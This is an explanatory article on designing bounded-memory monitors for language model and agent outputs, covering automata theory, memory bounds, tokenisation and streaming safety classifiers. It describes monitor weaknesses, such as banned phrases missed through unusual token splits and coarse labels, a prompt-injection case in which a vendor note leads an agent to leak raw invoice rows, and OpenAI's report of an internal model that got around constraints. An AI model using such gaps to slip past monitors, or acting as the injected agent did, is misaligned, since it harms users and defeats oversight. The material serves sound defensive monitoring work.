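# Bounded-memory monitors for detecting patterns in long model outputs

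## What a bounded-memory monitor is

A bounded-memory monitor is a program that reads a language model's output in order, one piece at a time, and flags a given pattern when it appears, keeping only a fixed amount of information between pieces. The pattern may be a banned phrase, a password copied into a message, or a forbidden order of events, such as a payment sent before anyone has approved it. The idea comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks one run of a system as it happens instead of proving something about all possible runs. It has a new use now that language models produce long outputs. An agent, which is a model that calls tools such as a file system or an email account to carry out a task, may work for days, and a monitor that rereads everything at every step becomes slow and expensive.

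A monitor reads a sequence of symbols, called the *stream*, once and in order. The symbols may be characters, tokens (the units of text a model produces at each step, often words or parts of words), events from a log, or vectors of numbers. The *state* is everything the monitor keeps from one symbol to the next. After each symbol, the monitor gives a *verdict*. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) describes the usual three verdicts: the stream satisfies the rule, the stream violates it, or it is too early to tell.

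### A rule that needs three states

An agent that manages files might have to follow the rule that no deletion may come before an approval. Specialists call this kind of rule *precedence*, and it is among the patterns that *VIGIL* (2026), a system for enforcing written policies on agents' tool calls, takes from older work on verification. If a log records the agent's run as a stream of three symbols, "approve", "delete" and "other", a monitor with three states can check the rule.

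| Current state | on "approve" | on "delete" | on "other" | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | flagged | waiting | too early to tell |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | satisfied |
| flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | violated |

The monitor starts in "waiting". On the stream *other, approve, other, delete*, it stays in "waiting" after the first symbol, moves to "approved" after the second, and remains there, so it does not flag the final deletion. On *other, delete, approve*, it moves to "flagged" at the second symbol and stays there after the approval.

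Order here means the order in which symbols reach the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) defines a trace with its events in order of delivery, not timestamp. If the record of an approval arrives after the record of the deletion it covered, the monitor above raises a false alarm.

The verdict "violated" is final in this design, which suits a monitor that can stop the agent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) adapts the execution monitor to LLM agents. This older kind of monitor halts a run at the first action that breaks the policy. A final verdict is less useful when the labels contain mistakes, since one wrong label ends the monitoring. For such cases, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) adds a reset, so that the monitor resumes after a violation and can count how often violations occur.

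The table above describes a *deterministic finite automaton*: a finite set of states, a set of symbols, a start state, a rule that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol, and an output for each state. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five parts for monitors learned from recorded agent runs. Their output is a number that estimates the risk that the run will soon fail.

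A *nondeterministic* finite automaton may have several possible next states for the same symbol, or none, and it flags a stream if at least one possible path ends in a flag. Suppose each approval names one of *k* files and covers only that file. A nondeterministic automaton can guess at the start which file will be deleted without approval and track only that file. The path ends if the file is approved and leads to the flag if the file is deleted before approval. This takes *k* + 1 states, one for each file and one for the flag. A deterministic automaton has to distinguish every possible set of files approved so far, so it needs 2^*k* + 1 states, including the flag.

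In this example, the nondeterministic automaton has a much shorter description than the deterministic one, but running it takes just as much memory. A real program can't guess, so it has to keep track of every state that some path could have reached. Here that means storing one bit per file, to record whether the file still lacks approval, and one bit for the flag. The total is *k* + 1 bits, the same as for the deterministic automaton.

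### Memory, program size and temporary computation

Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, define memory in a way that separates such cases. Their machine starts in a fixed state and computes each new state from the old one and the incoming symbol: Zₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(Zₜ, Yₜ₊₁), where Z is the state, Y the symbol and F the update rule. If the state can take K values, the memory is log₂ K bits, rounded up. The three-state monitor therefore has two bits of memory, however long the agent runs.

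The update rule is part of the program, and Feng and Meng do not count it as memory, so two monitors with the same memory can have programs of very different sizes. A table of the rule for 300 named files would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Code for the same rule takes a few lines. It keeps one bit per file, sets the bit when an approval of that file arrives, and flags any deletion of a file whose bit is not set. Both versions use 301 bits of memory.

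Temporary computation doesn't count toward the memory bound either, so a monitor can do heavy computation on each piece and carry very little forward. At each step, Huang and colleagues' system parses the agent's action and the tool's reply into a record, turns the record into weighted word counts, and assigns it one label from a small set. It can discard all of this before the next step. The automata that read the labels averaged between 5.0 and 32.3 states, depending on the setting, so storing the current state takes roughly three to six bits. On average, they reached 90.9% of a recurrent neural network's score on the same events, where the score measured how well each monitor ranked failing runs above safe ones.

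A monitor's memory is also easy to undercount. Anything the monitor stores about the past is state, and Feng and Meng say explicitly that this includes a cache of past symbols. The finite-state monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replays an agent's actions on a small automaton, and a detector fires when the agent has spent five or more consecutive steps in the same state. Other rules use the rate of cycles and the number of different states visited. To apply these rules, the monitor has to store more than the automaton's current state. It also needs a counter for the consecutive steps and, for each state of the automaton, a bit that records whether the agent has visited it.

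The small *t* on the update rule F means that the rule may depend on the position in the stream. Feng and Meng give the machine this position through a clock and don't count the memory needed to track it. A monitor that stores its own position counter needs more memory. For example, to flag any deletion among the first 100 events, a monitor with the clock needs two states, "flagged" and "not flagged", which take one bit. Without the clock, it also has to count to 100, which brings the total to 102 states, or seven bits. The difference stays modest for long outputs, since 20 bits are enough to number a million tokens, but two published memory figures may not be directly comparable if only one assumes the clock.

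The state must also hold enough information to compute later verdicts, not just the present one. Feng and Meng give the example of counting the ones among the last *n* bits of a stream. For *n* = 1,000, the count fits into ten bits. But a monitor that keeps only the count cannot update it, because it must subtract the bit leaving the window, and the count does not determine whether that bit is a 0 or a 1. To stay exact on every possible stream, the monitor must hold all 1,000 bits. In general, once two different histories have led such a machine to the same state, it cannot distinguish them, whatever symbols follow.

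### Why the theory helps although every computer is finite

Every real computer has finitely many states, so strictly speaking, every monitor has bounded memory. The bound is not an obstacle in itself, because even one kilobyte (8,192 bits) allows 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. A builder needs to find out how the required memory grows with the complexity of the pattern and the length of the output.

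Small changes to the deletion rule can greatly change how much memory the monitor needs. For the original rule, it needs two bits, however long the output is. If each approval covers only one deletion and unused approvals accumulate, the monitor has to count the unused ones. 20 bits are enough for a million events, and doubling the length of the run adds one bit. If approvals name files, the monitor needs another bit for each file. One kilobyte then covers 8,191 files, which is too few for a repository of ten thousand.

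It may therefore matter little in practice that no finite automaton can handle some pattern exactly. Henzinger and Saraç discuss a server's longest response time, the largest number of events between a request and its acknowledgement. No finite-state monitor can report it correctly on all streams, because it may exceed any limit. A monitor with too few states reports a value that is too low, and each additional state lets it count one step higher. But two 64-bit counters would be enough for any output that a language model will produce. Memory becomes a practical concern when it must grow linearly with the length of the output.

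Negative results are strong because the memory count excludes program size and temporary computation. If a pattern needs 10,000 bits by this count, no monitor with 1,000 bits can detect it exactly, even with better code or a larger classifier. This is true whether the monitor uses a neural network or a hand-written table. Positive results are weaker because a monitor with a tiny state may still need a program too large to store or too slow to run.

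### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can read the text itself. The one in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) checks a model's written reasoning, treating each stretch of text between blank lines as a step. For each step, it returns a safety flag, an error type, a confidence score and a short explanation, and it interrupts the model if it finds an error. It also keeps the original problem and all earlier steps so that it can spot contradictions between them. Its state therefore grows with the output, so its memory is not bounded, except by the amount of text its underlying language model can take in at once.

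Many monitors for agents instead read *labelled events*, which are symbols such as "payment approved" that a log or a classifier assigns to a stretch of output. The deletion monitor is one of these. One label may stand for thousands of tokens, so the stream is far shorter and the rules are simpler to state, but every labelling error carries over to the monitor. Coarse labels can also erase the pattern. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* replays a whole run in only 0.006 milliseconds, but on two of its four test sets most of its alarms were false, with a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 31.0% and 16.0%. The paper attributes this to the small number of distinct symbols in those automata, which left them unable to tell one kind of failure from another.

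The remaining place is inside the model. At each token, a language model computes long vectors of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations, and it can give a score without reading any text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. A probe carries state if it keeps a running score rather than scoring each token separately.

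### Patterns that no single piece contains

A monitor that examines each piece of output alone and then discards it has no memory, so it cannot detect some patterns. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request breaks the user's rule only because of where the file's contents came from.

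Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a monitor can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the origin of the files involved. A local violation is evident from the proposed action alone. Of the 36 attack templates in their benchmark, 24 are cumulative. Their monitor updates a state after every event and records which file the agent derived from which. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in the benchmark. The record grows as the agent creates more files, so this monitor's memory has no fixed bound either. The invoice rule alone would need only one bit per file, set if any of the file's sources contained raw rows.

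Giving a monitor more context does not guarantee that it tracks the right state. In the tests of *SafetyDrift* (2026), a monitor that matched keywords at each step detected 44.7% of the violations in agent runs, often too late to prevent them. A language model that judged each step without context detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. With three steps of context, it detected 57.9% and raised false alarms on 47.1%. The samples were small and the margins of error wide, but the extra context seems to have improved detection only slightly, and false alarms also rose.

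OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) discusses an internal model built to work autonomously for very long periods. The company had paused access to the model because of unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI writes that many safety controls judge actions one by one, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

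OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This is weak evidence because OpenAI gives no detection rate, the model may not have repeated the same behaviour in the replay, and the monitor was only one of several changes. OpenAI also doesn't describe what the monitor keeps between actions, so it may store the full transcript or something far smaller.

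NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the layered system the company had by October. Behind the probes, a model-based reviewer reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For the most sensitive work, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can go back through the transcripts of several context windows. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that coverage extended to most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

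## Choosing what the monitor reads: characters, tokens or labelled events

The builder of a monitor first has to decide what counts as one symbol: a character, a token, a sentence or a labelled event. This choice determines which patterns a small state can capture. A monitor with bounded memory is a finite automaton, but it rarely has to recognise exactly the sentences of English. Noam Chomsky's 1956 argument that no finite automaton can produce exactly those sentences therefore matters much less for monitoring than it seems to.

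### Why English is not a regular language

In this theory a language is a set of strings, and it is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* starts from pairs of dependent words. Two words in a sentence are dependent if replacing the earlier one makes the sentence ungrammatical and a suitable replacement for the later one corrects it. In "Either she calls or he writes", changing "either" to "if" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and also changing "or" to "then" corrects it.

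If a sentence has *m* such pairs, and all the earlier words come before all the later ones, a machine that reads from left to right must store *m* choices by the time it reaches the middle. With two options for each earlier word, there are 2^*m* possible openings, and each requires a different ending. If two openings led to the same state, the machine would wrongly accept the first opening with the second one's ending. It therefore needs at least 2^*m* states.

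This count is right only if each pair has to match separately, which Chomsky's written definition does not quite require. For example, a rule might require a string of 0s and 1s to contain an even number of 1s. Changing any digit in a valid string breaks the rule, and then changing any other digit restores it. The definition therefore allows any number of pairs, even though two states are enough to check the rule. The pairs in his English examples do have to match separately, so the argument holds for them.

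English has no limit on *m*, because it has sentence frames such as "If …, then …", "Either …, or …" and "The man who said that … is arriving today". Any declarative sentence can fill the first gap, including one built from the same frames. A writer can nest "if" and "either" in any order to any depth, and the matching "then" and "or" must follow in reverse order. However many states a machine has, some sentence needs more, so English is not regular.

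A machine with a small, fixed memory can link two symbols any distance apart. Chomsky describes a three-state machine whose strings begin and end with *a*, or begin and end with *c*, with any number of *b*s in between. A device that remembers only the last *n* symbols fails once the run of *b*s is long enough. Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, give an ordinary English sentence in which the plural subject "people" is the second word and its verb "are" is the seventeenth. To get the verb right, a machine that stores recent words must hold fifteen of them, which takes about 250 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, while a machine that stores only whether the subject is plural needs one bit.

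### Swiss German and crossing dependencies

A machine can handle nesting if it has a *stack*, a memory in which it adds and removes items only at the top, so that the most recently opened phrase is the first to close. A language is *context-free* if a finite automaton with an unlimited stack can recognise it. For some decades, linguists did not know whether every natural language was context-free.

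Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, used Swiss German to argue that natural language is not context-free. A Swiss German subordinate clause can put all its objects first and all its verbs afterwards, in the same order. The clause "we let the children help Hans paint the house" has the order *we – the children – Hans – the house – let – help – paint*. Each verb also determines the grammatical case of its object, with "let" requiring the accusative and "help" the dative. The links between objects and verbs therefore cross, whereas the English ones nest.

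The proof uses only clauses that have accusative objects ("the children"), then dative objects ("Hans"), and later the verbs, with every "let" before every "help". Case marking requires as many "let" verbs as accusative objects and as many "help" verbs as dative ones. If *a* and *b* stand for the accusative and dative objects, and *c* and *d* for "let" and "help", the grammatical clauses have the form *a*^*m* *b*^*n* *c*^*m* *d*^*n*, apart from some fixed phrases. A stack machine that stores the *a*s and then the *b*s has the *b*s on top when the *c*s arrive, so it cannot compare the *c*s with the *a*s without losing the *b*s. By a standard result, no other use of the stack helps.

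Shieber then uses the known facts that a context-free language stays context-free if one renames its words or filters it with a finite automaton. Renaming and filtering turn Swiss German into the set above, which is not context-free, so Swiss German cannot be context-free. The evidence about Swiss German came from interviews with four native speakers, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on the vast majority. Shieber acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment.

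### The reply that people nest only a few levels

Both proofs assume that sentences can nest to any depth. Miller and Chomsky themselves point out that people speak and hear language with bounded memory, so no speaker can produce all the grammatical sentences and no others. Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*. Their example, "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran", is grammatical, but most people would need pen and paper to check it. In their account, a listener who runs out of memory rejects the sentence as unnatural, and the sentences that remain form a regular language. A text can still be as long as a book, because the reader can check it one sentence at a time.

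This conclusion follows almost directly from the premise, since any device with finitely many states accepts a regular language. It is more informative to ask how many states people need. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) states that clauses rarely nest more than three deep in the middle of other clauses, citing Karlsson's 2007 corpus counts and later work by Jin and colleagues. Kornai's *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* argues that the strings of natural languages are regular and derives explicit upper bounds on the number of states.

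Shieber rejects this reply. He agrees that a limit of five levels, or even a hundred, would make the Swiss German construction context-free. But the same reasoning would make every natural language regular, and even finite, and he thinks linguists who accept it would lose far more than they gain. Chomsky objects that a limit on nesting makes a finite-state grammar possible but too complex to be useful. These are good reasons not to adopt a depth limit in a theory of grammar, but someone building a monitor can accept one if the resulting monitor is small and real outputs stay within the limit.

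However, the limit of three comes from human prose. Language models also write code and data files, which often nest more deeply. The builder should therefore measure nesting depth in recorded outputs of the kind the monitor will read.

### How much memory bounded nesting takes

Suppose a text uses *t* kinds of bracket and never has more than *d* open at once. To check that the brackets match, a monitor needs to store only an ordered list of the open brackets. There is one possible empty list, *t* lists with one bracket, *t*² with two, and so on up to *t*^*d* with *d* brackets. For two or more kinds, the total is (*t*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*t* − 1).

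For round and square brackets nested up to three deep, this gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 lists. An error state brings the total to 16, so the monitor needs four bits. On the text "( [ ] )", it goes from the empty list to "(", then to "( [", back to "(" and back to the empty list. On "( ]", it moves to the error state and stays there. In this design, a fourth unclosed bracket also leads to the error state. To distinguish nesting that is too deep from a wrong closing bracket, the monitor needs a seventeenth state and therefore a fifth bit.

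Hewitt and colleagues studied the same bounded case for recurrent networks, which are neural networks that carry a fixed-size vector of numbers, or *hidden units*, from one token to the next. They proved that generating exactly the well-nested strings requires a number of hidden units proportional to *d* log *t*, and that this many is enough. They count a network as generating exactly these strings if, for some fixed threshold, it gives every permitted next symbol at least that probability and every forbidden one less.

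The lower bound uses the same reasoning as Chomsky's count. With *d* brackets open, there are *t*^*d* possible lists, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so the network must be in a different state for each. If each unit holds *p* bits, *n* units have 2^(*np*) possible states, so *n* must be at least (*d* log₂ *t*)/*p*. The bound holds for any update rule.

The upper bound comes from networks whose vector works as a stack with *d* places, each storing one bracket in a short binary code. A simple recurrent network needs 6*d*⌈log₂ *t*⌉ − 2*d* units (the half-brackets mean rounding up). An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, needs half as many, or 3*d*⌈log₂ *t*⌉ − *d*.

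| Kinds of bracket | Greatest depth | Lists of open brackets | Monitor's memory, with one error state | Units in the LSTM construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 4 bits | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | 11 bits | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 88,573 | 17 bits | 50 |
| 100,000 | 3 | about 10^15 | 50 bits | 150 |

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that, in the last case, a general method that gives each state of the automaton its own unit would need about 10^20 units, far more than the construction needs. (They count *t*^(*d*+1) − 1 states, which is exact for two kinds of bracket and too high for more, but this doesn't affect how the result grows.) The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. In a preliminary experiment, trained LSTMs of the predicted sizes generalised well over a range of values of *t* and *d*.

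Chomsky's complaint about complexity is therefore only about program size. A table of states for the last case would have about 10^15 rows, while a three-place stack handles it in a few lines of code.

### The monitor does not have to recognise English

These counts matter only if the pattern itself involves nesting. To flag the phrase "wire the money", a monitor has to track how many of the phrase's 14 characters it has just matched, which takes 15 states, or four bits. It doesn't need to check whether the surrounding sentence is grammatical. The set of all strings that contain the phrase is regular, even though the set of English sentences that contain it is not, and the two sets give the same verdicts on English text.

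Shieber notes that a language can have a part that is not context-free and still be context-free as a whole. An extreme case is the set of all strings of *a*s and *b*s, which one state is enough to recognise, although it contains every language over that alphabet. No finite automaton can pick out the strings in this set whose second half repeats the first, which is another of Chomsky's examples. The builder should therefore count the states needed to detect the pattern and can ignore the complexity of the language around it.

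Some patterns depend on nesting. For example, a monitor might have to flag a delete command in a program unless the command is inside a comment. If comments can contain other comments, the monitor must track the depth. With one kind of comment and at most seven levels, the depth has eight possible values (0 to 7), so storing it adds three bits to the memory needed to recognise the command.

Patterns that concern meaning are much harder. "Gives dangerous advice" has no short description in terms of characters. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by one word, while two pieces of the same bad advice may have no words in common. In principle, the pattern is still regular for outputs of limited length, because an automaton can contain a list of any finite set of strings. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of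 100 tokens, and nobody could write down which of them are dangerous. Flammarion and colleagues deliberately leave meaning out of their argument that human language is regular, and add that checking meaning may take far more resources.

For such patterns, the finite-state monitor can read labels from a classifier. The classifier's program then encodes what counts as dangerous. If it processes each stretch of text separately, it adds nothing to the monitor's memory. Rules about actions often need no classifier, because a log of tool calls already supplies the labels.

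### One text, many token sequences

A monitor that reads a language model's output directly receives tokens. This complicates even a search for a fixed phrase, because several token sequences can spell the same text. Suppose the vocabulary contains the single letters of "token" and also the pieces "to", "tok" and "en". Then "tok" can be spelled in three ways and "en" in two, so six sequences spell the whole word.

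A *tokeniser*, the program that converts text into tokens, always produces the same sequence for a given text, but a model can generate that text as a different sequence. Cognetta and Okazaki (2024), in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, give the example of "racecar", which a tokeniser might split into "race" and "car". A model might instead produce "r", "a", "ce" and "car", and a monitor that matches only the tokeniser's sequence would miss the word.

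Their solution uses a *finite-state transducer*, an automaton that writes output as it reads. They first build a transducer from the vocabulary. It reads characters and emits a token after reading that token's full spelling. They then combine it with an automaton for the character pattern, so that it accepts only matching text. Finally, they keep the emitted tokens, discard the characters and merge equivalent states. This gives an automaton that reads tokens and accepts every token sequence that spells a matching text. Converting an automaton to deterministic form can make it exponentially larger, but Cognetta and Okazaki prove that their construction avoids this step and takes only polynomial time.

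For a monitor, the result amounts to a table that lists, for each state and each token, where the character automaton would be after reading the token's letters. Take a monitor for the string "car", with the states "nothing matched", "c", "ca" and "flagged". From "nothing matched", the token "race" leads to "c" and then back to "nothing matched", and the token "car" leads to "flagged". If the model wrote "racec" and "ar" instead, the first token would lead to "c" and the second to "flagged". The monitor's state always fits in two bits, but with 100,000 tokens the table has 400,000 entries. The builder can avoid the table by converting each token back into characters and passing these to the character automaton, which takes a few more steps per token. If the monitor can leave "flagged", the table must also record whether it reached that state partway through a token.

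Cognetta and Okazaki also show how an automaton can accept only the sequences that a tokeniser would produce. Their construction works even for byte-pair encoding, a common method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of rules. This is surprising because the method doesn't work from left to right and its merges form a tree, which would seem to require a stack. Each rule fits into a transducer with three states. To merge *a* and *b*, the transducer holds back an *a* until it reads the next symbol, then emits *ab* if that symbol is *b* and releases the *a* otherwise. A chain of these transducers, one for each rule, reproduces the whole method. Cognetta and Okazaki prove that the final automaton stays polynomial in size, although the obvious estimate triples with each rule, which would make even 30 rules impractical.

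The restricted version is meant for forcing a model's output into a required format, where unusual token sequences may worsen what the model writes next. A monitor should normally use the version that covers every way of splitting a phrase into tokens, because the restricted version misses a banned phrase whenever the model splits it unusually.

### Reading sentence by sentence

A single token carries little meaning, and a judgement on the complete response comes too late to stop it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead judges the response in chunks. A buffer collects the model's tokens until a punctuation mark, which can be a comma, ends the chunk. The monitor, a language model with four billion parameters, then judges the text so far as safe, uncertain or unsafe while the monitored model writes the next chunk. The user sees a chunk only after it has passed. The average test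 response had 160 tokens, with about ten tokens per chunk.

This overlap saves time. One check takes 36 milliseconds on average, so 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds if the model paused for each one. At speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write the next chunk, so the check finishes first and only the last check causes a delay. At 320 tokens per second, the total delay rises to about a tenth of a second. Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying responses at simulated speeds.

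SentGuard was compared with several other monitors, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, an eight-billion-parameter model that scores every token. The comparison used four public test sets and measured how many unsafe responses each monitor flagged within the first two sentences and how many safe responses it flagged at any point.

| Test set | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Caught within two sentences: token-level monitor | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: token-level monitor |
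|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard caught more in every case, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reading unit. The token-level monitor raised slightly fewer false alarms on two of the four sets, although Yu and colleagues argue that monitors that judge single tokens raise them frequently. Its largest deficit in detection, 36 percentage points on WildGuardTest, is probably due mostly to training data. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on partial responses labelled to show where the danger began. When they trained it only on complete responses, it caught 61.3% on this set, so the partial responses account for about 27 of the 36 points. A token-level monitor might gain as much from such examples.

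On StreamSafe, a benchmark built by Yu and colleagues, training on partial responses explains less of SentGuard's lead over the token-level monitor. SentGuard caught 89.8% within two sentences, against 66.9% when trained without partial responses and 36.9% for the token-level monitor. This test favours SentGuard because its training data came from the same collection. Detection is also measured in whole sentences, so a token-level monitor gets no credit for stopping a response mid-sentence.

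SentGuard rereads the user's request and the whole response so far at every check, so it is not a bounded-memory monitor. Checking an average test response of 160 tokens requires reading 1,360 tokens of output in total. With chunks of the same length, an output of 100,000 tokens would require reading about 500 million. Storing earlier computations would avoid most of the repetition, but the stored data would also grow with the output.

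A builder could bound the memory by giving the classifier only the newest chunk and a fixed number of earlier ones, and tracking the labels with a small automaton. Yu and colleagues did not test this, so their detection rates may not apply. The buffer also needs a limit. It normally holds about ten tokens, but the splitting rule does not treat program code specially, and a long stretch without the right punctuation could produce a chunk of any size.

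### Matching the unit to the pattern

Monitors that read different units can run side by side on the same output, so the builder can choose a unit for each pattern separately.

| Pattern | What to read | What the state holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string, such as a banned phrase or a known password | Characters, or tokens with a table that covers every spelling | How much of the string has matched | Misses other wordings and altered spellings |
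| A fixed format, such as a card number | Characters, or tokens with such a table | The position within the format | False alarms on harmless text in the same format |
| Brackets, quotations or comments with a known maximum depth | Characters, or tokens with such a table | The list of open brackets, or just the depth if there is only one kind | Fails on deeper nesting |
| A harmful meaning within a passage | Sentences or longer chunks, through a classifier | The labels that still matter, plus any earlier text the classifier needs | Wrong labels, and harm that only emerges across distant passages |
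| An order of actions, such as a payment before its approval | Labelled events, from a log where possible | Which relevant events have occurred | Missing, late or overly coarse labels |
| The origin of a file's contents | Labelled events that name the files | One bit per file for each kind of protected content | Memory grows with the number of files |

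## Working out how many states a pattern needs

The smallest number of states a monitor can have depends only on the pattern, so a builder can work it out before writing any code. The method uses a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, and it compares *prefixes*, which are beginnings of streams. Two prefixes are *distinguishable* if some continuation can follow both and requires a different verdict after each. Such a continuation *separates* the prefixes. It may be empty, because the prefixes may already require different verdicts.

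### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

Two prefixes belong to the same group exactly when no continuation separates them. By the theorem, some finite automaton gives the right verdict on every stream if and only if there are finitely many groups. The smallest deterministic automaton then has one state per group.

A correct monitor needs at least as many states as there are groups. If a monitor is in the same state after the prefixes *u* and *v*, any continuation takes it through the same states and produces the same verdicts in both cases. If a continuation separates *u* from *v*, the monitor's verdict after that continuation is wrong for one of them. Prefixes from different groups must therefore lead to different states.

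One state per group is also enough. Ganardi, Hucke and colleagues (2017), in *Automata theory on sliding windows*, use the groups themselves as states. The monitor starts in the group of the empty prefix, and the symbol *a* takes it from the group of *u* to the group of *ua*. The next group is the same whichever prefix in the current group we choose as *u*. If *u* and *v* are in the same group, so are *ua* and *va*, because if a continuation *z* separated *ua* from *va*, then *az* would separate *u* from *v*. Each state gives the verdict that its prefixes require, which is the same for all of them because the empty continuation does not separate them.

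Textbooks state the theorem for two verdicts, "accept" and "reject", but the proof works for any number.

### From the theorem to a procedure

The proof suggests a way to count the groups by hand:

1. Start a list that contains only the empty prefix.
2. Take a prefix from the list and add one symbol to it.
3. Compare the result with every prefix on the list. If each comparison yields a separating continuation, add the new prefix to the list. Otherwise, record which listed prefix it matches.
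4. Stop after extending every listed prefix with every symbol.
5. Take the base-2 logarithm of the length of the list and round up.

Take the rule that no deletion may come before an approval, with two verdicts, "flag" and "no flag". The list starts with the empty prefix. "Approve" joins the list because a subsequent "delete" is a violation after the empty prefix but not after "approve". "Delete" joins too, because it already requires a flag. "Other" matches the empty prefix because it changes nothing. After "approve" or "delete", no later event can change the verdict, so the remaining six extensions match prefixes already on the list. The list has three entries, so the three-state monitor for this rule is as small as possible.

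An unfinished list still proves that a monitor needs at least as many states as the list has entries, because every pair of entries has a separating continuation. Anyone can check the proof by working out the verdicts for both entries in each pair when followed by that pair's continuation.

A match is harder to establish, because no continuation of any length can separate the two prefixes. If the builder already has a correct automaton, even one with far too many states, software can do this part. Flammarion and colleagues recall a standard result that if two states of an automaton with |Q| states are not equivalent, some continuation of at most |Q| − 1 symbols separates them. For an automaton with 1,000 states, the search can stop at 999 symbols. Hopcroft's algorithm, which merges equivalent states, is much faster than trying every continuation. Its running time is proportional to the number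 of symbols in the alphabet times |Q| log |Q|.

### The state as a message

The same lower bound follows from a game between Alice and Bob. Alice has the first part of a stream and Bob has the rest. Alice runs the monitor on her part and sends its state to Bob, who continues the run on his part. If Bob can use the verdicts to answer a question about Alice's part, her message must have contained the answer. The monitor therefore needs at least as many bits of memory as the shortest message that would let Bob answer.

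Flammarion and colleagues use a version called the Index problem. Alice has a list of *n* entries, each with *k* possible values. Bob has a position in the list and must name the entry there. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his position. If the message has fewer than *n* log₂ *k* bits, there are fewer messages than lists, so two lists produce the same message. If Bob's position is one where those lists differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one.

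The game also gives a lower bound for the rule that every deleted file needs its own approval. Monitoring this rule takes *k* + 1 bits for *k* files. Alice turns a list of approved files into a stream of approvals. Bob adds the deletion of one file and learns from the verdict whether the file was on her list. Her message therefore needs at least *k* bits.

Flammarion and colleagues note that lower bounds of a similar size also hold for the Index problem when the players may use random choices.

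They use the game to study learning, which can take far more memory than running an automaton. With two or more symbols, a program that must exactly identify an unknown automaton with *s* states from a stream of strings it accepts needs memory that grows exponentially with *s* in the worst case. Running the finished automaton takes only log₂ *s* bits. A builder who wants to learn a monitor from recorded outputs should therefore keep the recordings and learn from them offline.

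### State counts for five common patterns

| Pattern | States | Example | Memory in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword of length *m* | *m* + 1 | *m* = 1,000: 1,001 states | 10 bits |
| At least *k* occurrences of an event | *k* + 1 | *k* = 1,000: 1,001 states | 10 bits |
| All of *k* event types, in any order | 2^*k* | *k* = 20: 1,048,576 states | 20 bits |
| Whether the symbol *k* places back was a 1 | 2^*k* | *k* = 20: 1,048,576 states | 20 bits |
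| Any of *N* identifiers appearing twice | 2^*N* + 1 | *N* = 1,000,000: 2^1,000,000 + 1 states | 1,000,001 bits |

For a keyword, the list consists of the keyword's prefixes, from the empty string to the whole word. For example, the letters from the sixth onwards separate the first five letters from the first three. They complete the keyword when added to the first five, but when added to the first three they give a text two letters shorter than the keyword, which cannot contain it. The monitor needs no other states, because it only has to track the longest prefix of the keyword that the text currently ends with.

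Counting occurrences works the same way. If the monitor must flag the *k*-th occurrence, then *k* − *j* more occurrences distinguish a count of *j* from any lower count, because only the count that started at *j* reaches *k*.

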